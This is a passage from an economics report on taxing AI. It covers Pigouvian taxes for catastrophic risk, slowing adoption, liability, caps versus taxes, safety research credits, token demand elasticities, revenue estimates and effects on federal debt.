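Apart from the 105 percent, these rates are in the same range as the 2 to 10 percent that Casar, Amodei and Weinberg would charge on tokens or AI revenue. But the tax in these models applies only to machines that replace workers, so a 5 percent tax on all AI would do more damage than the same rate does in the models.

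The tax rates calculated in this research also tend to fall over time. In *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, Nakatani and Miyamoto consider only the long run and find that the best tax rates on robots and capital income are both zero, because such taxes would discourage investment. A legislature that followed this research would write an end date into an automation tax. Companies would then have a reason to wait before automating, which is what Beraja and Zorzi want. Casar's rates, by contrast, would rise with unemployment and later fall back to 2 and 3 percent rather than to zero.

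## Economic theory on taxing AI to slow it and to pay for safety

The theorem against taxing inputs allows a Pigouvian tax on harm to outsiders, but the rate has to match the harm. Economists can estimate some harms fairly well. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) mentions a proposal to tax data centers 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour to reduce carbon emissions and air pollution. For a chip that draws 1.4 kilowatts and rents for $2 an hour, the tax would be about 7 cents an hour, or less than 4 percent of the rent. A catastrophe is much harder to price, because AI hasn't caused one yet and people disagree about how likely one is.

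### The tax on a small chance of disaster

For a risky activity, the expected harm from one more unit is the probability of disaster that it adds, multiplied by the damage the disaster would do:

Tax = Δp × H

The tax should equal Δp × H, where Δp is the added probability of a disaster and H is the damage to everyone except the taxpayer. Suppose a developer wants to spend $1 billion training a model, and a disaster would cost other people $30 trillion, roughly what the US economy produces in a year. If the training run adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of that disaster, the tax should be $300 million.

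The tax should be lower if AI development moves to countries that don't have one. Leakage, written L, is the share of the taxed activity that moves instead of stopping. If leakage is 50 percent, a tax that stops two training runs at home leads to one more abroad, so the world avoids the risk of only one. The best tax is then:

Tax = (1 − L) × Δp × H

A developer cancels a training run only if it expects the run to earn less than the tax. The most profitable run that the tax stops would therefore have earned about as much as the tax, and society gives up that value. In return, society avoids the harm from that run, minus whatever harm moves abroad. A tax higher than this net harm would stop some runs that were worth more than the harm avoided.

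This table applies the formula to the same $30 trillion disaster, with invented probabilities.

| Chance of disaster added by one run | Tax with no leakage | Tax with 50% leakage | Tax with 90% leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $30 million | $15 million | $3 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $300 million | $150 million | $30 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $3 billion | $1.5 billion | $300 million |
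| 1 in 1,000 | $30 billion | $15 billion | $3 billion |

The probability affects the size of the tax much more than the leakage does. A tax of $30 million would hardly affect a $1 billion training run, while a tax of $30 billion would stop almost any run. People who accept the same formula but assume different probabilities can therefore disagree about whether AI needs a small fee or a ban.

Leakage does more damage if foreign developers are less careful. If a run abroad is twice as risky as one at home, 50 percent leakage cancels the tax's whole benefit, and the best tax is zero. Leakage matters less for local harms. A data center that moves from Virginia to Texas stops burdening Virginia's grid, so Virginia can tax that burden in full.

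The Pigouvian tax on a training run depends on the risk that the run adds, but surveys of experts estimate the risk from AI as a whole. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. That risk can't simply be divided among training runs. If five developers are about to train equally dangerous models, there might be a 1 percent chance of disaster as long as any of them goes ahead. If one drops out, the chance is still 1 percent, so each run adds no risk and the tax is zero. Yet stopping all five would be worth $300 billion. To do that, a government would need either a rule or a tax high enough to stop every developer.

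### Slowing down to learn

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one, such as AI. The new technology improves faster, but it may turn out to be very harmful, and an industry that has switched may be unable to switch back. Every year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one, so the best plan is to start with the industries where AI could do the least harm and wait before using it in the others.

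In their numerical example, AI has a 20 percent chance of eventually causing a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. The harm in each industry would be one to five times its output, and half of the industries using AI would be unable to give it up. The best plan takes about 40 years to bring AI to every industry if AI raises annual growth from 2 percent to 2.6 percent, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 percent.

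In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly, because more capable AI also does more damage and, when growth is fast, relatively little is lost by waiting a few years. When the possible harm is smaller than what AI produces, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt AI sooner.

Acemoglu and Lensman would tax the use of AI before any disaster happens, to slow companies down. The rate is again a probability times a harm. For example, suppose an industry produces $100 billion a year, and a disaster would do $400 billion of harm a year, half of it to the industry's own firms. If the chance of the disaster this year is 1 percent, and the chance that the industry then can't stop using AI is 50 percent, the combined probability is 0.5 percent. The $200 billion a year of harm to outsiders, growing at 2.6 percent and discounted at 4 percent, is worth about $14.3 trillion today. The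 tax is 0.5 percent of that, or $71 billion a year, which is 71 percent of the industry's output.

After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance of one falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent, and the tax falls to 30 percent of output. If AI grows at 3.8 percent instead, the tax starts at 500 percent of output, which amounts to a ban. Casar's tax, by comparison, starts at 2 or 3 percent.

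These results assume that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not they use AI. The economist Joshua Gans questions this in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. If regulators learn from harms that appear in use, faster adoption reveals problems sooner, and the case for adopting quickly is stronger if companies can go back to the old technology. This is probably right for fraud and bad advice, but using AI widely is a poor way to learn about a disaster that nobody could undo.

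A uniform tax, such as a token tax, also can't change the order in which industries adopt AI. Acemoglu and Lensman note that AI disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. Under a uniform tax, such a platform would adopt AI before many safer businesses. They suggest banning AI in the most dangerous industries until people know more, and find that a ban and a tax together work better than either alone.

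### Training, use and other computing

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, AI improves at the same speed whatever the tax. The model therefore supports slowing the use of AI, but it can't be used to judge whether to slow the training of new AI systems. A tax should fall on use or training, depending on which creates the risk.

A token tax doesn't cover training, as Faivre and Cen warn, but it discourages training indirectly by making the finished model less profitable. Suppose a developer expects to spend $1 billion on training and then sell $5 billion worth of tokens that cost $3 billion to produce, for a profit of $1 billion. Suppose also that the developer bears 40 percent of any token tax and its sales don't change. A 10 percent tax would then reduce its profit by only $200 million, so it would still train the model. The token tax would have to reach 50 percent to eliminate the profit, whereas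 a $1 billion tax on the training run would do so directly.

Some dangerous uses of a finished model don't involve a sale either. A developer can use its own model to help design the next one, and a thief can run a stolen copy. Meanwhile, most of the tokens companies sell go to harmless work such as summarizing contracts.

A tax on all AI computing would cover training, sales and internal use. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI uses around 10²⁷ FLOP a year to answer its users, and that the training of leading models is approaching the same amount, so a tax that left out either would miss a lot of computing. But most computing isn't dangerous. If companies spend $100 billion on computing, of which $1 billion is for dangerous training runs, a 30 percent tax on all of it costs them $30 billion, $29.7 billion of which falls on everything else. A tax on training alone would be more precise,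 but developers could respond by training smaller models that do more reasoning for each answer, which moves computing from training to inference.

### Liability and tests before release

A government can also make a developer pay for harm after it occurs. This legal liability works like a Pigouvian tax, but it doesn't require officials to estimate the probability of harm.

In the model in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), liability for damage leads to the right decisions if the developer and society agree about the risk, but not if the developer is too optimistic. For example, releasing a product might earn a developer $100 million and might do $5 billion of damage. The regulator puts the chance of damage at 10 percent and the developer puts it at 1 percent. The developer expects to pay $50 million in damages, so it releases the product, even though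 the regulator expects $500 million of harm.

A $500 million tax before release would stop this developer. But a developer can also release a product to a limited number of users first to find out how harmful it is. Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. To get a test of the right size, the regulator would have to adjust the tax to what the developer privately believes about the product's harm. If the regulator asked, developers would exaggerate their worries to lower their tax. Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator instead set the number of test users, then use the results to decide whether to allow a full release.

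Taxes do better in this model than that conclusion suggests. After the test, the regulator can get the right outcome by charging nothing for a safe product and taking all the revenue from a harmful one. A tax could also keep the test to the right size by taking all the revenue of any developer that exceeded that size, though it would then be a permit system in effect. If a release is irreversible, as when anyone can download the model, a test can't prevent later harm, and the regulator should allow the release if it expects more benefit than harm.

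Liability also fails when the damage is more than a company can pay. A developer worth $100 billion that creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $30 trillion disaster causes expected harm of $3 billion. But it can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $10 million. A tax charged in advance avoids this problem. Compulsory insurance might too, but Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from corporate policies.

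Unlike a compute tax, liability rewards caution, at least up to the amount a company can pay. Under a compute tax, a developer would owe the same per FLOP even if it spent $100 million on security and halved the risk. Faivre and Cen consider lower taxes for models that score well on safety benchmarks, but they warn that companies could pass the tests without becoming much safer. Bornstein and Bedi mention a deposit that developers would get back with interest if their models caused no safety problems for a set period. A $1 billion deposit would encourage developers to prevent accidents of about that size, but it would be far too small for a $30 trillion disaster.

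Faivre and Cen see taxes as a supplement to other rules. A tax can start quickly because governments already have tax auditors and companies already have accountants. But companies may treat the tax as permission to continue a harmful activity. This is especially concerning for unsafe AI development, because the harm may be irreversible. They also think putting a price on some harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, may be wrong in principle.

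### Fixing the price or the quantity

A tax sets a price and lets companies decide how much AI to develop or use, while a cap limits the quantity and lets companies trade permits, which sets the price. If a government knew exactly what AI was worth to companies, it could get the same result either way. In 1974, the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which is better when the government doesn't know this.

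Suppose a government wants five large training runs a year and expects a tax of $2 billion per run to achieve that. Each additional run is worth $200 million less to developers than the one before. Developers will carry out ten runs if every run turns out to be worth $1 billion more than the government thought, and none if every run is worth $1 billion less. With a cap of five instead of the tax, they would carry out five in either case.

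In Weitzman's analysis, the cost of missing the target depends on how the harm changes from one run to the next:

Advantage of a tax over a cap = σ²(c − b) / 2c²

Here σ is the typical error in the government's estimate of what a run is worth, c is how much that value falls with each additional run, and b is how much the harm per run rises. In the example, σ is $1 billion and c is $200 million. If every run does the same harm, b is zero and the tax is better by $2.5 billion. If each run does $1 billion more harm than the one before, the cap is better by $10 billion.

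A cap makes sense if the danger increases sharply at a known point, but it has less of an advantage if nobody knows where that point is. If the danger is equally likely to begin with any of the next 20 training runs, each run has a 5 percent chance of triggering it. The expected harm is then about the same for every run, which favors a tax. Guerreiro and colleagues prefer limits on quantity for a separate reason, which is that regulators can't observe what developers believe. Neither a tax nor a cap on FLOP would keep AI's abilities constant, because better training methods get more out of the same computing.

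Bornstein and Bedi propose a cap-and-trade system for AI to cut emissions and help smaller companies compete. Each year, the government would give companies free permits for the computing they use to serve their customers, and efficient companies could sell the permits they didn't need. The system would leave out training because Bornstein and Bedi fear that capping it would hurt research. The permits would be free to keep companies from moving abroad, so the system would raise no money.

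In this model, a permit price of m per FLOP reduces a company's computing from (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) to (k/(a + m))^(1/(k+1)), where a is the cost per FLOP and k describes how quickly more computing improves the results. A tax of the same size would have the same effect. If k is 1 and a permit costs as much as the computing itself, the company uses 29 percent less computing.

That calculation treats the number of free permits as fixed, but the proposal ties it to how much computing each company does, so that successful companies don't run short. A company that just meets the efficiency standard and doubles its computing would eventually get twice as many permits. This rewards companies for using less electricity per FLOP, but it doesn't cap the total.

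### Tax credits for safety research

A government could make safety research cheaper instead of making AI more expensive. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025) proposes a 25 percent tax credit for research on AI security and for responsible development. The group argues that competition leads companies to neglect safety. One of its examples is OpenAI, which disbanded its "superalignment" safety team less than a year after creating it.

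Axios reports that a company would qualify only if it spent more on this research than in the previous year and published its findings. The group asked Republicans in Congress, who had almost no interest in new AI regulation, to include the idea in a reconciliation bill.

The requirement to publish is a good reason for a subsidy because other developers can use the findings for free. In theory, 25 percent is the right rate if each dollar of research is worth 25 cents to outsiders. The requirement to spend more each year is harder to defend. If the credit covers all of a company's safety research, a company that spent $100 million last year would get about $25 million if it spent one dollar more this year, but nothing if it spent one dollar less. Developers that lose money and owe no income tax would also get no immediate benefit unless Congress paid them the credit in cash.

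Law professors Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel want to redesign existing research tax credits to favor AI safety and give customers a credit for buying safe AI, according to TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*. Companies that didn't comply would pay escalating tax penalties, which would fund public safety research. The customer credit would probably increase total AI use, so it would be better suited to making AI safer than to reducing its use.

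Both plans require tax officials to decide what counts as safety research. Making a model follow instructions more reliably can make it safer, but it also makes the model easier to sell, so companies could claim a credit for work they were going to do anyway. Eyal and Arbel already accuse the industry of "safety-washing".

### How much money safety could need

Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much a country should spend to reduce existential risk from AI. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. Jones compares this with COVID-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

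His formula for the share of output to spend, s, is:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, δ is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1 percent for δ and 180 for V give 1.8 percent.

Jones's main estimate is much higher. He assumes that there is a one-time extinction risk of 1 percent after ten years, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending a full year's output would achieve half of that reduction. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for the decade. This estimate counts only people alive today. Giving modest weight to one future generation raises it to 29.5 percent. Across 10 million combinations of assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent and was at least 1 percent in about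 65 percent of them.

In about a third of the combinations, however, the best amount to spend was zero. Spending is worthwhile only if the first dollar reduces the risk enough, and it doesn't if the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. The most doubtful assumption is how much safety the money would buy. Jones has no data on this, so he tries a wide range of values.

One percent of US output is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school. Casar's 3 percent tax would raise that much only if AI revenue exceeded $10 trillion. Spending 15.8 percent of output would cost about $4.9 trillion a year, roughly what the federal government collects in all taxes.

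Jones ends by asking whether to tax GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and spend the money on safety research. His model can't be used to answer this, because it assumes AI development will go ahead and leaves out where the money comes from. An income tax could pay for the same research. The main reason to prefer a chip tax is that it would also slow AI. The COVID-19 comparison gives some support to slowing AI, since the 4 percent was lost output, and output lost by slowing AI could be worthwhile for the same reason. But Jones found in earlier work that if AI also reduces deaths from other causes, it can be worth accepting fairly large risks to develop it.

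### Revenue and restraint

The invented token market can test the argument by Gordon and Patel that slowing AI and raising money "pull in opposite directions". The application company buys 100 million tokens a month without a tax, and each dollar of tax per million tokens reduces that by 9 million. If t is the tax in dollars, then:

Revenue = t × (100 − 9t)

| Tax per million tokens | Tokens bought (millions) | Revenue | Value of lost trades |
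|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 91 | $91 | $4.50 |
| $3.00 | 73 | $219 | $40.50 |
| $5.50 | 50.5 | $278 | $136 |
| $8.00 | 28 | $224 | $288 |
| $10.00 | 10 | $100 | $450 |

Up to a tax of about $5.50, a higher tax both raises more money and reduces AI use further, so the two goals don't conflict. At that point the company already buys only about half as many tokens as before the tax. The conflict that Gordon and Patel describe begins with higher taxes. The government can raise $219 with a tax of $3, which cuts purchases by 27 percent, or with a tax of about $8.11, which cuts them by 73 percent.

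The tax rate that raises the most revenue depends on how demand responds to price. If the elasticity is −1.5 at every price and buyers bear the whole tax, revenue peaks when the tax is 200 percent of the price, at which point purchases have dropped by 81 percent. Measured elasticities are uncertain, but over a wide range of rates, a higher tax can both slow AI and raise more money for safety.

Governments still have good reasons to keep the tax well below the peak. Raising it from $3 to $5.50 brings in $59 more but prevents another $96 worth of trades, which makes sense only if the tokens do considerable harm. Higher taxes on AI also reduce what the government collects from taxes on the profits of AI companies and their customers. Leakage makes the conflict worse, because the government loses the revenue from AI that moves abroad without slowing AI worldwide.

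Slowing AI conflicts less with raising money for safety when AI is growing. If AI computing would triple in a year without a tax but only doubles with one, the tax has cut computing by a third, yet the tax base has still doubled. A government can also use a separate tax for each aim, such as a high tax on the largest training runs to slow AI and a low tax on consumer AI services to raise money. A single tax can't meet both aims if it is meant to stop the taxed activity completely, because it would raise nothing if it succeeded.

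If the main aim is revenue, Gordon and Patel would rather tax capital income more effectively. The Congressional Budget Office expects federal debt to grow from 101 to 175 percent of GDP by 2056. In the model by Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, debt would still reach about 126 percent in the most favorable AI scenario. Taxing AI's capital gains at ordinary income rates would bring debt below today's level. Gordon and Patel see some merit in a tax on windfall profits, which wouldn't discourage AI use, but they say such profits are hard to identify and the tax might not raise much revenue for years.

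### Paying for oversight

A tax could pay for oversight while staying far below the peak. Faivre and Cen report that the National Institute of Standards and Technology requested $73 million for AI for fiscal year 2027, including money to expand its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Jones's 1 percent of output is more than 4,000 times that request. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI needs at least $3.6 billion worth of chips just to answer its users. A one-time charge of about 2 percent on those chips would cover the request for a year.

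Faivre and Cen want a steady source of money because Congress sets agency budgets every year and its priorities change. Companies can pay for their own compliance, but no single company will pay for all the shared testing, incident reporting and auditing that regulators need.

Their precedent is the fee that tobacco companies pay toward the Food and Drug Administration's regulation of tobacco. Congress sets the total, which reached $712 million in 2019, and the agency divides it among the companies, largely by market share. When people smoke less, the charge per cigarette rises and the agency still gets the same amount. An AI regulator funded this way could slow AI without shrinking its own budget, whereas one funded by a fixed charge per token or training run would lose money whenever it succeeded in slowing AI.

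A fee can also become outdated. The 2009 law that created the tobacco fee didn't charge makers of e-cigarettes, but regulating e-cigarettes later became a large part of the agency's work. An AI fee that applied only to companies training very large models could have the same problem if smaller models became dangerous.

Earmarking the money can work. Faivre and Cen point to California, which raised tobacco taxes after a 2016 ballot measure and used part of the revenue for prevention programs in schools. But an earmark doesn't guarantee that a regulator's total budget will grow. If the AI center receives $10 million from the general budget and a new fee brings in $20 million, Congress can withdraw its $10 million, and the center gains only half of what the companies pay. An earmark also makes it harder to move money when needs change.

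Faivre and Cen warn that AI companies may shape the tax. They have money and technical expertise, while the workers, consumers and residents who would benefit from it are scattered and less organized. The companies could ask for narrow definitions and exemptions that leave smaller competitors or customers paying most of the tax. Research has linked corporate lobbying to lower effective tax rates.

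## Measured demand for AI and estimates of revenue

The elasticity of demand in the invented token market, −1.5, was an assumption. Nobody knows the real figure, because economists have had no token tax to study. They instead study price differences that have other causes, mostly on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models and can switch between them by changing a line of code.

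### How buyers respond to price

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates how demand responds to price when the model stays the same. Several companies often host the same open model at different prices, so a higher price can't reflect a better model. Based on 32,539 daily observations, the price elasticity of demand is −0.55 with no allowance for differences between models, −1.08 when comparing hosts of the same model, and −1.11 when also allowing for lasting differences between the hosts. A host that raises its price by 10 percent therefore loses about 10 percent of its tokens.

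Most of those tokens probably go to another host, though. If a tax raised every host's price by 10 percent, customers couldn't avoid the increase by switching hosts. Demirer and colleagues say the elasticity for the whole market is substantially smaller, but they don't estimate it. Some of the switching comes from OpenRouter's software, which automatically sends requests to cheaper hosts. The estimate also leaves out closed models, which accounted for most of the tokens, because nearly all their hosts charge the same price. On the other hand, it covers only the short run, and companies may take years to decide how much to use AI.

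*State of AI* (Aubakirova and colleagues, 2026), OpenRouter's own usage study, finds a much smaller elasticity of about −0.06. Across models, a 10 percent lower price goes with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. But better models cost more and attract more customers, which hides the effect of price. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, cost 38 times as much per token as the small open model Qwen 2 7B Instruct and had about 9,000 times the usage. The estimate is a correlation across products, so it is weak evidence of what customers would do if all prices rose.

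The newest estimates come from Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. They track 261 model versions weekly, adjust for capability, speed and other features, and find a price elasticity of demand of about −0.7 for the median version. They suspect this is too low, because a developer facing an elasticity between 0 and −1 could earn more by raising its price. Working backward from developers' profit margins gives −1.4 to −1.9, and their methods together give estimates from −0.7 to about −2. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, explains that better estimates are hard to get because the posted price of a given model barely changes.

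All of these figures describe a price rise for one model or host. Zhang and colleagues' model can be used to roughly estimate the effect of a tax on all paid models, because it includes an "outside option" of free services and small models without benchmark scores. That option recently had 19 percent of the market. If the tax didn't apply to it, the elasticity for paid models together would be the single-model price coefficient times 0.19, or between −0.13 and −0.38. A 10 percent price rise would then cut paid use by 1 to 4 percent. The calculation holds total tokens fixed, so it leaves out customers who would use less AI. A reasonable short-run range for the whole market is therefore about −0.1 to −1.1.

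Even that range comes from an unusual group of customers. Half of OpenRouter's classified tokens go to programming, and its data don't include large companies with negotiated contracts or people using ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues think OpenRouter's customers are the most price-sensitive part of the market.

The growth of AI use doesn't show how strongly demand responds to price either. OpenRouter's volume rose from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, or about 36-fold a year, while the average price paid fell by 17 percent a year. If lower prices had caused all of that growth, the elasticity would be around −19, which is implausibly large, so better models and new customers must explain most of the growth.

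### How much of the tax reaches customers

Pass-through is the share of a tax that ends up in the customer's price. It has not been measured directly for AI, but developers' pricing offers some clues. Demirer and colleagues find that closed models change price in 1.8 percent of weeks, compared with 5.5 percent for open models, and that a new version often launches at its predecessor's price. If the government taxed developers directly, they might absorb the tax until their next launch. A tax added at checkout would reach customers at once, as OpenRouter's 5.5 percent fee on credit purchases does.

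In the longer run, the effect on prices depends on the form of the tax. The median gross margin in Zhang and colleagues' data is 73 percent, so tokens that sell for $1.00 cost 27 cents to serve. If the government charges the developer 10 cents for those tokens, the cost rises to 37 cents. A developer that keeps the same percentage margin would then raise its price by 37 cents, to $1.37. An ad valorem tax of 10 percent would raise the price to only $1.10. This assumes that customers' elasticity stays the same as the price rises, which may not be true. More than 20 hosts sometimes compete to serve the same open model, which leaves them less room for a markup, so they would probably raise their prices by about the amount of the tax.

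Many customers pay a monthly subscription instead of a price per token. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* describes subscriptions as menus of token budgets. A developer could respond to a token tax by keeping the monthly fee and shrinking the token budget, so customers would bear the tax without seeing a higher price.

### How investment responds

The best evidence on investment concerns equipment in general. In *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior* (2017), Eric Zwick and James Mahon studied more than 120,000 US firms and found that bonus depreciation raised investment in eligible equipment, relative to other equipment, by 10.4 percent between 2001 and 2004 and by 16.9 percent between 2008 and 2010. Those effects are large for a tax break worth a few cents per dollar of equipment. Ending the break for data centers, as Wyden and Warner want, would cost a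 profitable operator about 2 percent of the price of its chips, so the effect on investment might not be trivial.

The response would probably be smaller than in that study, however, because small firms there responded 95 percent more than large ones, and the biggest AI investors are among the largest companies in the world. Zhang and colleagues cite plans by the four largest US cloud providers to invest about $325 billion in 2025, and forecasts of more than $500 billion for 2026. While chips are scarce, a higher tax may also lower the price Nvidia can charge without reducing the number of chips sold.

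Wamhoff and colleagues suggest "economic depreciation", under which a company would deduct an asset's cost as the asset loses value. They expect this to remove the tax code's preference for machines over workers, but they don't estimate how much investment would fall. The change would matter for chips, which companies write off in their accounts over five or six years, but it might matter little for trained models. Zhang and colleagues find that a leading model version loses half its share of OpenRouter revenue within 12 weeks and 96 percent within a year, so deducting its training cost immediately is close to economic depreciation. The data and methods that a developer carries over to its next model lose value more slowly, at 40 to 50 percent a year.

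### From lower use to delay

If AI use is growing quickly, a tax that reduces it sets it back by only a short time:

Delay in years = −ln(1 − cut) / ln(growth factor)

If AI use triples every year and a tax cuts it by 10 percent, use reaches each later level five weeks later than it would have without the tax (0.105 / 1.099 = 0.096 years). It still triples each year after the cut.

Zhang and colleagues report growth rates equivalent to OpenAI's revenue tripling each year and Anthropic's growing 4.5-fold. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading models grows by a factor of four to five each year. The table applies the formula to these rates and to OpenRouter's token volume.

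| What is growing | Growth per year | Delay from a 10% cut | Delay from a 50% cut | Delay from a 90% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue | 3-fold | 5 weeks | 33 weeks | 109 weeks |
| Anthropic's revenue, or training compute | 4.5-fold | 4 weeks | 24 weeks | 80 weeks |
| OpenRouter's tokens | 36-fold | 1.5 weeks | 10 weeks | 34 weeks |

The elasticity studies cover only the use of finished models, so the cut in the training row is assumed rather than derived from a particular tax. For use, the elasticities allow a rough estimate of the delay a tax would cause. If use triples each year and customers bear the whole tax, a 10 percent tax delays use by five weeks at an elasticity of −1.1 and by four days at −0.13. A 3 percent tax like Casar's would delay it by 11 days at most. A full year's delay would take a tax of about 170 percent at −1.1, or 800 percent at −0.5.

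The delay from a constant percentage tax doesn't grow each year unless the tax also leaves developers with less money to improve their models. If that slowed annual growth from 3-fold to 2.9-fold, AI use would fall behind by another 1.6 weeks every year. This effect could eventually matter more than the immediate drop in use, but the elasticity studies don't measure it.

### Revenue now

Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026), puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. A 3 percent tax on that revenue would raise $3 billion a year. A 10 percent tax would raise $10 billion if customers didn't respond and $9 billion if the price elasticity of demand were −1.1. Congress's official scorekeepers usually subtract roughly a quarter from the gross receipts of an excise tax, because the tax reduces the income that other taxes apply to, so the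 3 percent tax would raise a little over $2 billion a year on net.

A 3 percent tax on today's $100 billion of AI revenue would raise $3 billion, far too little to fund a jobs program during mass unemployment. If each job in Casar's program cost $60,000 a year with benefits, $3 billion would pay for 50,000 jobs. A million jobs would cost $60 billion, which would require either $2 trillion of AI revenue taxed at 3 percent or a 60 percent tax on today's revenue. Casar's tax rates would rise with unemployment, but they would have to rise enormously unless AI sales grew too.

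There are few published estimates for the bills, and they are hard to compare. Salinas expects her electricity tax to raise $1.76 billion a year. Wamhoff and colleagues cite estimates that Sanders's fund would start with about $7 trillion, but that is the value of the shares it would hold, not annual revenue, and it would fall if AI companies' share prices fell.

Revenue from a per-unit tax depends heavily on which tokens people use. An AI agent rereads the same instructions and files many times while it works, and developers charge much less for text they have recently processed and stored, or "cached". *PCF All The Way Down* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens of new input, $20 per million of output and 20 cents per million of cached input. If an agent rereads 10 million cached tokens, reads 500,000 new ones and writes 100,000, each part costs $2, for a total of $6 for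 10.6 million tokens, not counting the charge for storing text.

Cuban's upper limit of 50 cents per million would add $5.30 to that bill, or 88 percent. Amodei's 3 percent would add 18 cents. This job costs an average of 57 cents per million tokens, even with a leading model, so a 50-cent tax raises its cost by a far larger percentage than it would raise a price of $10 per million. Some ordinary uses cost even less. Demirer and colleagues found that legal applications on OpenRouter paid an average of 16 cents per million input tokens in late 2025, so the tax would have quadrupled the price of the text a law firm sends to a model.

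OpenRouter handles 164 trillion tokens a week, or about 8.5 quadrillion a year. A tax of 50 cents per million tokens would raise about $4.3 billion a year from this one marketplace if usage didn't fall. Cuban suggested a rate below 50 cents and would exempt open models. If the average price is around 60 cents per million tokens, a 50-cent tax would equal more than 80 percent of the price, while a 3 percent tax on the same tokens would raise about $150 million a year.

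### Revenue as prices fall

A 3 percent tax and a tax of 1.8 cents per million tokens raise the same amount when the average price is 60 cents per million tokens. As the price falls below that, the per-token tax raises more than the percentage tax. The table starts with $100 billion of spending at 60 cents and shows what each tax would raise two years later, ignoring any response to the taxes.

| Two-year change | Average price per million tokens | Spending | 3% tax raises | 1.8-cent tax raises | 1.8 cents as share of price |
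|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 cents | $100 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion | 3% |
| Price halves, tokens double | 30 cents | $100 billion | $3 billion | $6 billion | 6% |
| Price falls 17% a year, spending triples each year | 41 cents | $900 billion | $27 billion | $39 billion | 4.4% |
| Price falls 71% a year, tokens grow 10-fold in total | 5 cents | $84 billion | $2.5 billion | $30 billion | 36% |

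The last two rows use price trends that Zhang and colleagues measured. The price of a given level of capability has fallen by 71 percent a year, but the average price paid has fallen by only 17 percent a year because customers keep moving to better models. If customers decide that cheap models are good enough, the average price could begin to fall as fast as the price of a given capability. An ad valorem tax would then raise less even as AI use grew. A per-unit tax would keep raising money, but it would become a much larger share of the price without any vote in Congress.

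A different weakness of a tax on training FLOP is that it would raise less from a given level of performance as training methods improve. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. The frontier model in the data tax example took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so a tax of $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP would cost its developer $90 million. A developer matching that model a year later would owe $32 million, and two years later $11 million. By then the training run would be only just above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in Sanders's bill.

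The total tax base could still grow, because developers also use better methods to build more capable models. If the largest training runs keep growing 4.5-fold a year, the leading run two years later would owe about $1.8 billion. The falling tax on a given capability is therefore a bigger problem for a government that wants to keep that capability out of reach than for one that wants revenue. To keep the tax on that capability constant, the government would have to raise the rate nearly threefold every year.

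### AI and the federal debt

AI could affect the federal budget far more through the rest of the economy than through any special tax. Gordon and Patel base their argument for taxing capital income on simulations in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026). The simulations start from the Congressional Budget Office's 30-year debt projection and assume faster growth in productivity, meaning output from the same labor and capital.

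| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fewer workers | Who gets the extra income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to current income |
| More inequality | 0.5 points | None | Workers and capital owners in the top fifth |
| Job losses and new jobs | 0.5 points | 2% | Workers and capital owners in the top fifth |
| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Capital owners in the top fifth |

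With shared gains, GDP is 16 percent higher after three decades and debt is lower by 39 percentage points of GDP. Tax revenue rises in dollars but hardly changes as a share of GDP, and it accounts for only 2 of the 39 points. About 30 points come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy. For example, Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices, not wages. Dynan and colleagues doubt that this would last, since Congress has usually kept most spending outside the big benefit programs steady as a share of GDP. If it did so again, much of the improvement would disappear. If faster growth didn't raise interest rates, debt would be another 12 points lower.

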